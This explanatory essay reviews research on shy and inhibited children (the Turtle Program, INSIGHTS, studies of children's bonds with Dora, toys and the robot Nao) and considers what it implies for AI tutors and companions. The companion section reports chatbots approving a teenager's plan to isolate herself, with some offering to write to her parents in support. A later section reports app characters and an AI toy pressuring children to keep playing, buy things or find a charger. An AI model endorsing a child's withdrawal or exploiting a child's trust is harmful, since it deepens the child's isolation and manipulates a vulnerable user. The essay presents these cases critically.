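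The Turtle Program, which Andrea Chronis-Tuscano, Kenneth Rubin and colleagues developed in Maryland, works with the children as well. Parents and children meet in separate groups for eight weeks. The children practise introducing themselves, asking someone to play, and coping with disappointment. The parents first learn to follow the child's lead in play, then gradually expose the child to feared situations while a therapist coaches them through an earpiece. In the first trial, researchers assigned 40 inhibited preschoolers to the programme or to a waiting list. Observers saw children in the programme approach their peers more often, and teachers saw less anxiety in them, according to *Preliminary perceived intervention changes and engagement in an evidence-based program*. This evidence is more convincing than reports from parents who had just taken part in the programme themselves.

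*Early intervention for inhibited young children* (Chronis-Tuscano, Novick and colleagues, 2021) compared the Turtle Program with Cool Little Kids in 151 families. A year after treatment, the children's anxiety did not differ overall between the two programmes. Children in both had become less inhibited and less anxious, and their parents accommodated them less. The Turtle Program did more to make parents warm and less controlling, and it worked better for socially anxious parents. But every family received one programme or the other, so the trial can't separate the benefits of treatment from the effects of growing a year older.

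To test whether the children improved because their parents accommodated them less, Novick, Meyer and colleagues, in *Testing reciprocal associations between child anxiety and parenting across early interventions*, used four rounds of measurements from the same trial to see which change came first. In the Turtle Program, a drop in accommodation predicted a later drop in the child's anxiety, and vice versa. Neither pattern appeared in Cool Little Kids, although accommodation and anxiety both fell. How warm or controlling parents were during observed play didn't predict the child's later anxiety in either programme. Parents rated both their own accommodation and their child's anxiety, so a more hopeful parent might have reported improvement in both. The results fit the theory that accommodation keeps anxiety going, but they don't prove it.

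### An AI that always waits

Maya could spend the Saturday of the party with an AI companion instead. It would answer at once, never tease her, and never bring along another child. Her mother might let her miss a party, but she would still send her to school on Monday and would worry if nobody came to the house. A companion would not respond to Maya's isolation unless a designer built that in. Loneliness might in time lead her to approach a classmate, but she may have less reason to do so if an AI relieves enough of it.

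The psychologist Anne Maheux makes a similar argument in Children and Screens' *AI Companions and Kids* (2025), a recorded panel discussion. She fears that anxious young people will avoid human company in favour of chatbots and become more anxious as a result. She cites research on adults in which talking to an AI eased loneliness briefly, but loneliness tended to rise in the long run. She expects the same in children but says nobody has the data yet. *Beyond algorithms*, which Vosloo and Aptel (2025) wrote for UNICEF, also suggests that a chatbot that readily agrees might nudge a shy child to talk only to chatbots and stay indoors.

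Some chatbots have approved of withdrawal when a user proposed it. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist on the same panel, had posed as various troubled teenagers to ten chatbots. One was a 14-year-old girl who wanted to spend a month in her bedroom, talking only to her AI friends and an AI therapist, while her parents left meals outside the door. Nine of the ten supported the plan, and several offered to write to her parents supporting it. Clark chose an extreme request, and newer models may answer it better. But Maya would probably never announce such a plan. She would just stay at home a little more often, and a companion that objected only to dramatic proposals would let that pass.

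A tutor, by contrast, can give a child more time without removing the demand. If it waits two minutes and then asks again for 13 − 7, Maya still has to work out the answer. If it drops the question whenever she goes quiet, it accommodates her just as her mother did over the party. But even a tutor that keeps asking hard questions doesn't make her face the fear of being wrong in front of the class, and if she takes every question to the program, she never has to raise her hand.

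### Practice as a first step

Defenders of such systems can reply that gradual exposure has to start with something easy. A child who can't yet ask a classmate to play might be able to rehearse asking with a program. The Turtle Program itself teaches children how to introduce themselves and uses role play to prepare them for a show-and-tell. Vosloo and Aptel accept that AI could support children who struggle with social anxiety. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, who chaired the Children and Screens panel, reported on a survey of more than a thousand American teenagers. Many who used AI companions said they had applied skills they practised there, such as apologising or starting a conversation, in real life.

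This is a good reply, but only for an AI that leads the child on to practice with people. Children in the Turtle Program rehearse with other children from the first session, so they face some of what they fear while they learn, whereas a chatbot removes most of it. Maheux found that young adults with an AI friend very often said that it didn't judge them, and almost half liked that it couldn't see them. Those qualities make a chatbot an easy place to begin, but they may also leave the fear of being judged as strong as before, even after hours of conversation. Maheux thinks the benefits of practice disappear unless the young person goes on to use the skills with people.

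A tutor or companion built on this principle would treat rehearsal as temporary. Maya might practise asking a girl in her class to join a game, first by typing the words and then by saying them aloud. The program would suggest trying them on her mother that evening and on the girl at break the next day. Later it would ask how that went and help her choose another step. If she hadn't managed the last one, it would let her pick a smaller one and wouldn't scold her, because the toddlers in Rubin and colleagues' study did badly with mothers who took over or belittled them. After a few attempts it would stop offering the same rehearsal. This resembles the parents' role in Cool Little Kids. A parent or teacher would still have to arrange the meetings with other children.

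The program's records could look the same for weeks whether the practice is helping Maya or the AI has become a comfortable retreat, because in both cases she would talk more, hesitate less and come back willingly. A more useful measure is how often she starts an exchange with another child without prompting from an adult or the AI. That number should rise over the following weeks if the practice is working, but it will stay flat or fall while her time with the program grows if the AI has become a retreat. Her teacher could count these exchanges at break, ideally without knowing which children use the program.

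The count would also need a comparison with similar children who don't have the AI, since many inhibited children improve anyway. In the Melbourne comparison group, the share with an anxiety disorder fell from 43 per cent at age six to 30 per cent at the last check. Robb suggested that companies could judge a companion by "how successfully did you navigate this child off the platform" and into a real social situation, though he doubted that any do.

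## INSIGHTS: teaching adults to work with a child's temperament

Cool Little Kids and the Turtle Program serve families whose children share one kind of temperament, but a schoolteacher has to manage every kind in one class. INSIGHTS into Children's Temperament, which Sandee McClowry developed at New York University, trains teachers and parents to recognize different temperaments and adapt to each. Researchers have randomly assigned whole schools to it, which makes it the closest thing to a large test of tailoring to temperament in schools.

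### Four puppets

The programme lasts ten weeks. In the New York trials, teachers and parents attended weekly two-hour sessions, mostly in separate groups, and the children had a weekly 45-minute lesson in their classroom. *Long-Term Effects of Social-Emotional Learning on Academic Skills* (McCormick, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2020) describes the four puppets that represent common temperaments. Hilary the Hard Worker is industrious, Fredrico the Friendly is sociable and eager to try things, and Coretta the Cautious is shy. Gregory the Grumpy is "high maintenance", meaning he gives up easily, moves about a lot and gets upset quickly. About half of all children match none of the puppets, so the adults also learn the separate dimensions of temperament and use them to understand individual children.

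*Testing the Efficacy of INSIGHTS on Student Disruptive Behavior* (McClowry, Snow and colleagues, 2009) describes a three-part course for adults. In the first part, adults learn to recognise behaviour as an expression of temperament, to reframe it by seeing its strengths as well as its drawbacks, and to respond in ways that help. A teacher who believes a restless boy is defying her may treat him differently once she sees how hard he finds it to sit still. The second part covers discipline strategies matched to each temperament. Adults also learn that accepting a child's temperament doesn't mean being permissive. The third part covers situations that a child's temperament makes difficult. If a situation would overwhelm the child, the adult removes or reduces the challenge. If the child could cope with some support, the adult gently encourages the child to try.

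For example, a shy pupil may dread taking part in a school assembly. If her teacher judges that she is likely to be very distressed, the teacher has her practise with a friend, then with a small group, and then with the whole class, acknowledging her effort each time. The pupil still takes part in the assembly, and the preparation is much like the gradual exposure that therapists use with inhibited children.

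In the children's lessons, the class watches videos of the puppets in everyday situations, sees how they react, and then helps the puppets solve problems. When Coretta hesitates to ask her teacher for help, the children and the other puppets encourage her to speak up.

### A first trial in six schools

McClowry and colleagues first tested INSIGHTS in six inner-city schools, randomly assigning each school to either INSIGHTS or an after-school programme where teachers read books aloud. They analysed results for 116 first- and second-grade pupils and their 42 teachers. Boys' aggression towards others fell by 0.32 of a standard deviation more in the INSIGHTS group than in the reading group, and their attention problems fell by 0.45 more. INSIGHTS made no significant difference for girls, perhaps because they had fewer problems to begin with.

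The evidence came entirely from teachers' questionnaires, and the INSIGHTS teachers had just spent ten weeks learning to see difficult pupils more favourably. They rated 72 per cent of their boys as more intellectually competent than before, compared with 30 per cent in the reading group. The training could have produced that result even if the boys had not changed. The INSIGHTS boys also started out more aggressive, averaging 4.03 on a seven-point scale against 3.06 in the reading group, and were still more aggressive afterwards, at 3.57 against 3.11. Unusually high scores tend to fall towards the average anyway, which may account for some of the improvement.

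### The trial in 22 New York schools

The main trial was larger and measured more. Between 2008 and 2012, McClowry and her colleagues randomly assigned 11 low-income elementary schools in New York City to INSIGHTS and 11 to a reading programme. They enrolled 435 children, most of them Black and about nine in ten eligible for free or cheaper school lunches. The classroom and teacher sessions ran for ten weeks in kindergarten and another ten in first grade, with new teachers. Parents took the course only in kindergarten. On average, teachers attended 9.4 of their ten sessions and parents attended just under six. In the comparison schools, children had ten weeks of extra reading after school, and their parents and teachers attended two workshops on early literacy.

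*An Examination of the Efficacy of INSIGHTS* (O'Connor, Cappella and colleagues, 2014) reports that the INSIGHTS children improved faster than the comparison children in reading, maths and sustained attention. Their behaviour problems decreased over the two years, while those of the comparison children increased. NYU's Steinhardt school of education puts the effects at 0.55 of a standard deviation for reading, 0.31 for maths, 0.39 for attention and 0.54 for behaviour. An effect of 0.55 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 71st.

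Teachers again rated behaviour, but the researchers tested reading, maths and attention directly, so a teacher's kinder opinion of a pupil could not raise those scores. The reading result is especially surprising because only the comparison children got extra reading. O'Connor and colleagues calculated that fewer behaviour problems accounted for part of the gains in reading and maths, and that better attention accounted for part of the gain in reading.

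The team also looked separately at children with the two temperaments most likely to cause trouble at school, high-maintenance and shy. *Getting a good start in school* covers the 69 high-maintenance children in the trial. Those in INSIGHTS schools became less disruptive and spent less time off task, and by the end of first grade they were more engaged in lessons than similar children in the reading schools. NYU Steinhardt gives effects of 0.42 for disruptive behaviour, 0.33 for off-task behaviour and 0.35 for engagement. For shy children, it reports gains of 0.40 in critical thinking, 0.36 in maths and 0.22 in engagement. The funder's summary, *Testing the Efficacy of INSIGHTS in Enhancing the Academic Learning Context* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2008), attributes the shy children's academic gains partly to greater engagement.

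For the high-maintenance children, the largest effect was on their relationships with their teachers, at 0.65, and the researchers concluded that these better relationships explained part of the improvement in behaviour. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much the programme improved relationships and how strongly better relationships went with better behaviour among children who had the same programme. Combining the two estimates gives the share of the improvement in behaviour that seems to have come from better relationships. This explanation is plausible, because a teacher who no longer takes Gregory's outbursts personally scolds him less, which gives him less to fight about.

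The second step is weaker because the researchers randomised schools, not relationships. A boy who calms down for some other reason becomes easier to like, so better behaviour may have improved the relationship. Teachers also rated both the relationship and the disruptive behaviour, so a more favourable view of a boy would have improved both scores.

### Why reviewers disagree

The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Review of the Report "Enhancing the Academic Development of Shy Children"* (2016) reports much less favourable results from the same trial. The team's paper on shy children used teachers' ratings of academic skills and trained observers' records of pupils' engagement. The Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, gave the trial's design its top rating but did not accept the researchers' method of filling in missing data, so it recalculated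 the results from figures they supplied. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring INSIGHTS.

| Measure | All pupils, spring of kindergarten | All pupils, autumn of first grade | Shy pupils, spring of kindergarten | Shy pupils, autumn of first grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | −0.22 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Language arts | −0.13 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
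| Maths | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Engagement | 0.12 | −0.27 | – | – |

In the spring of kindergarten, one to three months after the first round of sessions, none of the differences was statistically significant. Among all pupils, the academic ratings were slightly lower in the INSIGHTS schools. By the autumn of first grade, the shy pupils in INSIGHTS schools had significantly higher ratings for critical thinking. Their advantage in maths was about as large as the one NYU Steinhardt reports, but with only 99 shy pupils it could easily have been due to chance. For engagement among all pupils that autumn, the review's main text reports no significant difference, but its notes give a p-value of 0.02, which would normally count as a significant result in favour of the reading programme.

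The two accounts don't directly contradict each other. The Clearinghouse's review did not cover the reading and maths tests behind the main trial's headline results, or any results from the second ten weeks of INSIGHTS. But if the first ten weeks had noticeably helped most pupils, their teachers should have seen some improvement. The result for shy pupils' critical thinking is more convincing than a teacher's rating usually is, because by that autumn the children had new teachers who had not yet taken the course. But it was the only significant result among six tests on the shy pupils.

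Other official and semi-official ratings are higher. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, rates INSIGHTS "Effective" at reducing behaviour problems. Evidence for ESSA's *NEW INSIGHTS into Children's Temperament (INSIGHTS)*, an entry in a guide to school programmes, gives it the top rating, "strong". Both rely on O'Connor and colleagues' paper, so a head teacher could find the same 22 schools cited as evidence of a strong effect and of no significant effect, depending on which outcomes the reviewer examined. The version now offered differs from the one in the trial. Adults take six online lessons at their own pace, each followed by a remote group session, and the class teacher leads the children's lessons.

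### What lasted

McCormick and colleagues followed 353 of the New York children through their state test scores. The INSIGHTS group scored 0.28 of a standard deviation higher in English in third grade and 0.24 higher in fourth, but no higher in fifth or sixth. Maths scores did not differ in any year. INSIGHTS pupils who had started kindergarten with stronger academic skills kept an advantage in English up to sixth grade, so the benefit lasted longest for the children who needed it least. The two groups' average English scores were almost the same before the researchers adjusted for the children's backgrounds and schools, which makes the English result fragile.

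*Long-Term Effects of Social–Emotional Learning on Receipt of Special Education* used the school records of 1,634 pupils. Pupils from INSIGHTS schools were less likely to have received special education by the end of fifth grade, but no less likely to have repeated a year. The difference in special education apparently came from low-income pupils. Fewer INSIGHTS pupils may have needed special help, or adults may have referred fewer of them for it.

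School records contain little information about attention or behaviour, so the team also tried to find the original 435 children in middle school and test them again. They planned to measure attention and achievement directly and to survey pupils and teachers, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Does Early Intervention Benefit Social-Emotional and Academic Development in Middle School?* (2016). NYU Steinhardt says the team completed almost 200 assessments. But the findings the Institute lists all come from school records, so they don't show whether the early gains in attention and behaviour lasted.

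### A repeat in rural Nebraska

McClowry was an author of all the New York studies, so a trial by another team is useful. *Promoting Higher Quality Teacher–Child Relationships* (Rudasill, Reichenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18 rural schools to INSIGHTS or to teaching as usual. McClowry trained the teachers but did not help write the paper. The 127 kindergarten children were nearly all white, and far fewer of them were poor than in the New York studies.

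INSIGHTS teachers' ratings of closeness to their pupils rose from 4.32 to 4.55 on a five-point scale, while ratings in the comparison schools stayed at about 4.3. The increase was similar whatever the child's temperament. Conflict did not fall overall. By spring, children who were easily upset had more conflict with their teachers in the comparison schools, but not in the INSIGHTS schools. This difference was the only significant result in eight tests of whether the programme's effect depended on temperament.

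The team then followed the children into first grade and tested their self-regulation. In April 2026, the What Works Clearinghouse reviewed this study, *The Effect of INSIGHTS on Developmental Trajectories of Children's Self-Regulation* (2024), and gave it its top rating for design. Among the 133 pupils, those in INSIGHTS schools did significantly better on two direct tests at the end of the programme. They averaged 52.2 against 49.7 on a game in which children do the opposite of what they are told, such as touching their toes when they hear "touch your head". On a test of sustained attention they averaged 10.5 against 9.9. The Clearinghouse did not find the earlier difference in closeness significant, though Rudasill and colleagues had. The gains in self-regulation are modest, but they are consistent with the attention result from New York and don't depend on teachers' opinions. The comparison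 schools had no extra programme, so additional attention from adults could also explain the gains.

### Was it the matching?

The New York trial compared the whole INSIGHTS package with extra reading. INSIGHTS teachers had about twenty hours of training, including general classroom management, while teachers in the comparison schools had about four. Parents also took a course, and children had weekly lessons in empathy and problem-solving, led by an outside facilitator who had spent a semester preparing. Because the trial tested all these parts together, it can't show whether matching strategies to temperament was the part that worked. After the smaller trial, McClowry and colleagues asked whether a single component would have been enough.

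The results for shy and high-maintenance children don't show whether tailoring to temperament caused the gains. If teachers had become calmer, clearer and better organised with everybody, disruptive children would probably have gained most because they had the most room to improve, and this would look like successful tailoring. McClowry and colleagues describe the Good Behavior Game, in which whole classes regulate their own behaviour as teams, with no attention to temperament. It also reduced disruption, particularly among boys. General programmes can raise achievement too. McCormick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Durlak and colleagues in which social and emotional learning programmes with several components, like INSIGHTS, improved academic performance by an average of 0.26 of a standard deviation. INSIGHTS is unusual among such programmes in being based on temperament.

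INSIGHTS also seems to have changed whole classrooms. NYU Steinhardt reports that the organisation of first-grade classrooms improved by 0.93 of a standard deviation and teachers' emotional support by 0.68. *Instructional Support and Academic Skills* (McCormick, White and colleagues, 2018) found that pupils gained more in maths when their classmates were shyer on average. First-grade teachers in these classes also improved more in how they stimulated and challenged their pupils. Shy children tend to get less attention from teachers and take part in fewer back-and-forth exchanges, so these classes may have had the most to gain from better teaching. Some of the benefit may well have come from teachers learning to draw out quiet pupils in general, which doesn't require a separate strategy for each child.

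To isolate the effect of matching strategies to temperament, researchers would have to give two groups of teachers the same hours of training, the same strategies and the same puppets. One group would choose strategies according to each pupil's temperament, and the other would use the full set with everyone. If the first group's pupils did better, the difference would be due to matching. This would be difficult in schools, because teachers in the second group would have to avoid adjusting to their pupils, which most do by instinct. The developer of an AI tutor could do it more easily by giving every child the same quality of help but using temperament to choose strategies for only a random half.

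### Strategies, not personalities

INSIGHTS changed how adults interpreted a child's behaviour, what they asked of the child and how much help they gave. It didn't ask teachers to change their own personalities. Coretta's teacher, who taught Gregory in the same class, did not become shy to match Coretta or boisterous to balance her. Even if matching turned out to be what made the course work, the trials would support an AI tutor that adapts its tasks and help, but would not show whether it should also change its voice, humour or warmth.

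Such a tutor would have the same manner with Maya as with a bolder child who also typed 34. The bolder child might go straight to explaining the sum to a classmate, while Maya would work up to it in smaller steps.

An AI that adapts privately to Maya would also leave out the classroom lessons used in the New York schools. In those lessons, the whole class practised encouraging Coretta to ask for help, and shy children learned how things looked to Gregory and Fredrico. If only Maya's tutor knows that she needs time to warm up, the girl she wants to play with at break may still take her silence for dislike.

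## Toddlers taught by a toy character that knew them

INSIGHTS trained teachers but did not change their personalities. Psychologists at Georgetown University came closer to redesigning the teacher. They gave toddlers an interactive toy character and, for some of the children, programmed it with the child's name and favourite things. Three months later, the toddlers watched a video in which the character taught a small lesson. The researchers did not measure temperament, but they studied what happens to learning when a child grows attached to an artificial teacher, as Maya may to a tutor that suits her well.

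### Measuring a one-sided friendship

Researchers devised the idea of a parasocial relationship to describe viewers' feeling that they know someone on a screen. An early account called it "intimacy at a distance", according to *Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers*. A four-year-old may adore Dora the Explorer, the heroine of an American cartoon, and believe whatever she says, though Dora can't know that the child exists. The programme's makers encourage this by having Dora ask viewers a question, pause, and carry on as if she had heard them answer. The Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *You've got a friend in me* explains that such exchanges can grow into a relationship over time. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research*, Bond and Calvert proposed that toys of the character and encouragement from parents also strengthen the relationship.

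Sandra Calvert, who directs the Georgetown laboratory, and her colleagues surveyed parents about their child's favourite character and grouped the questions whose answers rose and fell together. *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, 2020) reports three groups. The first combined attachment to the character with treating it as a person, the second concerned how real the character seemed to the child, and the third concerned the character's human-like needs.

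When the researchers questioned children aged three to six directly, the answers fell into similar groups, but only one group was consistent enough to use. Its four questions cover whether the character is cute, is a friend, and makes the child feel safe, and whether the child believes what it tells her. The child answers each by touching one of five smiley faces. Because trust is one of the four items, a high attachment score partly means, by definition, that the child believes the character.

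Parents and children agree only loosely about these bonds. In three studies of Dora, parents' ratings of how much their child liked her correlated with the child's own attachment score at 0.23 to 0.32. Calvert and colleagues take this as support for the children's questionnaire. But even at 0.32, parents' ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in children's scores, so parents may well misjudge how much a character matters to their child.

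### Three months with a toy

Toddlers often can't do with real objects what they have just watched on a screen. In a 2011 experiment on seriation (putting things in order of size), Calvert's group tested whether a bond with the character would help. Toddlers aged 21 months watched a puppet line up cups by size and nest the smaller ones inside the larger, then got real cups to play with. Those who had watched Elmo, from *Sesame Street*, did better than those who had watched DoDo, a character they didn't know. *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* suggests that a child who already knows the character may not use up working memory on it and so can concentrate on the cups, which would explain the result even if affection played no part.

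Elmo may just be a better performer than DoDo, so Gola, Richards and colleagues (2013) made an unfamiliar character familiar to toddlers. From 18 months, one group watched videos of the character and played with it as a plush puppet. At 21 months, they watched it demonstrate the task. A second group saw only the demonstration, and a third saw nothing. According to the Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed STEM Studies*, toddlers who knew the character did significantly better than those who had seen nothing, while those who had seen only the demonstration did not. Among the toddlers who knew the character, those who had nurtured it in play later scored higher.

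Calvert, Richards and Kent (2014) then tested whether personalising the character helped, with 48 toddlers in three groups. Two groups played with an unfamiliar interactive toy for three months, starting at 18 months old. One group's toys were programmed with each child's name and favourites, and the other's were not. At 21 months, both groups watched their character demonstrate seriation on a screen and were then tested on it. A control group of the same age took the test without seeing a demonstration. Toddlers with the personalised toy did significantly better than the control group, but those with the ordinary toy did not. The personalised group also became more nurturing towards the toy over the three months, and more nurturing was associated with better scores.

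Familiarity alone is a less likely explanation, because both groups had three months with their toy. But the Children's Digital Media Center reports how each group compared with the control group, not how the two toy groups compared with each other. One group can pass the threshold for statistical significance and another just miss it even when the difference between them is small. With about sixteen toddlers in a group, a few quick learners could have decided the result. The researchers also didn't assign any toddlers to nurture a toy. A toddler who is advanced at pretend play may both put a toy to bed and copy a demonstration well, even if nurturing the toy doesn't help with the copying.

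The personalised toy may also have worked simply by holding attention. Toddlers notice their own names, so they may have played with the toy for longer and known it better by the time of the test. If so, the name helped by getting the children to play, and a tutor would gain less from using the name of a nine-year-old who already has to do her homework.

In these experiments, learning was associated with the child's affectionate care for the toy. Designers of a gentle tutor for Maya usually want the program to comfort the child, which the toddler studies didn't test.

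The researchers didn't test an adapted personality either. They supplied the child's name and favourites, so the toy did not infer anything about the child, and it did not become quieter for a wary toddler or livelier for a bold one. Temperament might still affect the result, since inhibited toddlers might need the three months of getting used to the toy more than others. To find out, researchers would have to measure inhibition at 18 months and compare how much wary and bold toddlers gained from getting to know the character.

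### Sums with Dora

A toy that repeats a child's name does far less than a tutor that responds to what the child says. Between 2015 and 2017, Calvert and colleagues built a maths game in which Dora seemed to understand children, but a researcher hidden behind a screen was listening and picking her replies from a menu. This set-up, which psychologists call a Wizard of Oz design, let the team study a responsive character before reliable software existed. Across three studies, 217 children completed the game. Nearly all were between four and six, and most had college-educated parents.

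The children helped Dora shop for her cousin's birthday party. Three balloons came down a conveyor belt, then one more, and Dora asked, "What does 3 and 1 make?" If a child got it wrong, the balloons came again more slowly. If that failed, they came one at a time while Dora counted along, and as a last resort her monkey friend gave the answer. Dora also made small talk, such as asking which colour of balloon the child liked best.

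In the first study, among the 37 children who had not already mastered the sums, each extra point on the five-point attachment scale was linked to giving correct answers almost six seconds sooner. Children who responded to more of Dora's maths questions were also faster, but responding to her small talk was not linked to speed.

Temperament could explain part of the link between affection and speed. The clock ran until the child answered correctly, and when a child said nothing, the hidden researcher typically waited about seven seconds before responding. A quiet child therefore got a slow time even if she knew the answer. A sociable child might both warm to Dora and answer aloud right away, so affection and speed would be correlated even if affection didn't help with arithmetic.

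In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 94 children to play a game with Dora or the same game with no characters, guided by an unseen woman's voice. Both versions responded to the child's answers. Children were just as quick with the voice as with Dora. Afterwards an experimenter gave them four similar sums with real stickers, crayons and other objects. Among children who didn't already know the rule, the Dora group got about half a problem more right than the voice group. Calvert and colleagues suggest that Dora helped children carry the lesson over because they already knew her on screen and as a toy.

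Fondness for Dora again went with somewhat faster answers, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This time the calculation combined both groups, and more than half of the children had only heard the voice. If fond children were faster even without Dora, her presence can't have been the reason. The team later combined the children who had played with a responsive Dora in the second and third studies and found the link again, with answers about three and a half seconds faster per point of fondness. Nobody reported the same figure for the children who had only heard the voice, which would have been a more informative check.

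The third study used Dora again but varied whether she responded to the children. For half of the 73 children she reacted to what they said, and for the rest she carried on regardless, as she does on television. On a later task with four problems, the children with the responsive Dora solved about two-thirds of a problem more on average. They also answered 92 per cent of her maths questions, against 70 per cent in the other group, and this seemed to explain part of their advantage. But the unresponsive Dora didn't let children try again or help them after a mistake, so the study mainly confirms that children learn more when a teacher notices their errors and responds to them.

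Small talk had no measurable effect in any of the three studies. In a comment in *Socializing Artificial Intelligence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the Georgetown team contrasts this with work by Justine Cassell's group, which found that rapport went with learning. The team thinks small talk may matter more with a new character than with one the children already know. Calvert and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Finkelstein in which African American second- and third-graders worked on science with a virtual classmate. The children's rapport and scientific reasoning improved more when the classmate used African American dialect for small talk and standard English for the science than when it used standard English throughout. Unlike the character in the toddler experiments, the classmate changed its manner to suit the children, though it matched their way of speaking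 and not their temperament.

Calvert's plans involved matching the character to a child's taste. In BOLD's *Children's favorite media characters as teachers*, she describes a game in which the researchers could replace Dora with a child's favourite character. Hardly any parents in the three studies named Dora as their child's favourite, so the children might have bonded more strongly with another character.

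### Bonds with things that answer

By 2021 many families had a device that could respond without a hidden researcher. In *Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents*, Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021) asked parents how their children talked to and felt about assistants such as Alexa and Siri. According to the Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed Surveys*, parents' answers about 58 children aged three to ten fell into groups much like those for cartoon characters: attachment, treating the assistant as a person, and how real it seemed. Children who talked to the assistant more had stronger bonds with it.

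Hoffman and colleagues conclude that children develop close emotional ties with these devices. But their analysis shows only that the questions group together in the same way for Alexa as for Elmo, which would be possible even if most of the bonds were weak. Because the parents answered only once, the survey also can't show whether talking builds affection or affectionate children talk more.

Research on generative AI has since grown quickly. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found that social ties were the most common outcome in the research it covered, appearing in 20 studies. Some children treated a chatbot as a close friend they could tell secrets to, and others as a parental figure who could share their burdens. These ties appeared from early childhood through adolescence. However, the number of studies doesn't show how many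 children form such bonds or how long they last, and researchers who set out to study attachment are likely to report it.

Scholars disagree about whether "parasocial" describes relationships with chatbots. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a 2026 paper on early childhood, treats children's relationships with chatbots as a modern extension of parasocial ones. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that the term is wrong for agents that answer back. Banks describes a parasocial relationship as one-sided, imagined, predictable and low-effort, with a character who behaves the same way whatever the viewer does. People who apply the word to chatbots tend to mean "unreal".

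Banks has a point about conversation. Maya can interrupt a chatbot, argue with it and change what it says next, and she can't do that with Dora. The bond is still one-sided in the respect that matters most for her welfare, because the program has no friendship to offer in return. But the dispute affects measurement, because the Georgetown questions came from research on television characters and don't cover what only a responsive agent can do, such as remembering a secret or asking about it the next day. *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2025) addresses this problem.

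### What else trust can do

In a 2022 webinar for Children and Screens, Naomi Aguiar, who worked on the Dora studies, described trust as the key to the real-world effects of these imaginary relationships. A child who trusts a character is more willing to learn from it and to do what it suggests, whether or not the suggestion is good for her. Georgetown University's *$1.25 Million NSF Grants Explore Media Characters' Role in Early Learning* announced two grants for Calvert that reflect both effects, one to study how characters such as Elmo and Dora can teach early maths and the other to study their use in food marketing.

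App developers already use the bond to keep children playing. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* examined apps used by 160 children with an average age of four. In 33 of the apps, about a quarter, characters pressed the child to continue or showed disapproval when the child stopped. In *My Talking Tom 2*, for example, a cartoon cat asks "Do you want to give up?" when the player declines to start the next level. Characters promoted purchases in 25 apps. Those characters had fixed lines, but an AI companion could tailor its words to the child it was pressing, and a five-year-old may not need much pressing. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a boy who began searching the house for a charger after his AI toy ran low on power and told him to find one.

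A designer can't limit a child's trust in a tutor to arithmetic. If Maya believes her tutor when it tells her she can manage a hard sum, she will probably also believe it when it tells her she needs to spend another half-hour with it. Personalisation makes this more serious, because children in the toddler study came to nurture the personalised toy more.

The Dora studies suggest a partial solution. Much of the benefit came from responding to the child's answers, and the unseen voice did that as well as Dora, at least for speed. A tutor could respond closely to Maya's mistakes while doing little to make her love it. She might lose some of the help that Dora gave with real objects, but that help amounted to half a problem in a sample of 64 children, a small loss if the alternative is a bond that a company can exploit.

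### Telling children that a robot feels nothing

Another approach is to let the bond form but tell children plainly what the character is. Caroline van Straten and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Earlier researchers had shown children how robots work, or let children control them, and found little change in how the children saw the robots. Van Straten's group suspected that those explanations had little effect because a child can know that people built a robot and still believe that it likes her.

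In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spend about twelve minutes with the robot Nao. The robot chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced, while an assistant controlled it remotely. An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked. After it mentioned being happy about winning, she said, "Nao doesn't feel anything!" She also turned it away from the child, and it went on talking as if the child were still in front of it. With the other half, she spoke for just as long about unrelated things, such as fairy tales and football. The robot said the same things to every child. Afterwards, the children rated statements from 1 to 5.

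| What the children rated | Unrelated remarks | Told what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao thinks, chooses and has feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the last. The children accepted that Nao couldn't think or feel, and trusted it somewhat less, but still felt close to it. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, imaginary companions and treasured objects, so they may not need to think something is alive to love it. Closeness was already high after twelve minutes with a robot that could say only what its programmers had prepared. In an announcement from the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten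 suggested that researchers ask how little it takes for a child to see a robot as a potential friend, instead of how to make robots more human.

The fall in trust is hard to interpret. The trust questions were about whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret. Some children may have reasonably concluded that honesty doesn't apply to a machine. Others may have felt that Nao had been hiding something, since the experimenter kept revealing facts that the robot had not mentioned.

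The group's later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), had the robot itself tell children that it was a machine and lacked human abilities. Among 276 children aged eight to ten, those who heard this trusted the robot less and also felt less close to it. The sample was nearly twice as large as the earlier one, so it could detect a smaller difference, and an admission may also affect a child more when it comes from the robot. Yet in another of the group's experiments, with 168 children, neither a robot's description of itself nor the sight of its human operator changed closeness or trust. Designers therefore can't rely on honest labelling to weaken a child's bond with a robot.

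In the 2023 experiment, part of the drop in closeness seemed to come from children seeing the robot as less like themselves. If feeling similar to a robot brings a child closer to it, a companion built to share Maya's shyness might strengthen her attachment even while it tells her truthfully that it has no feelings.

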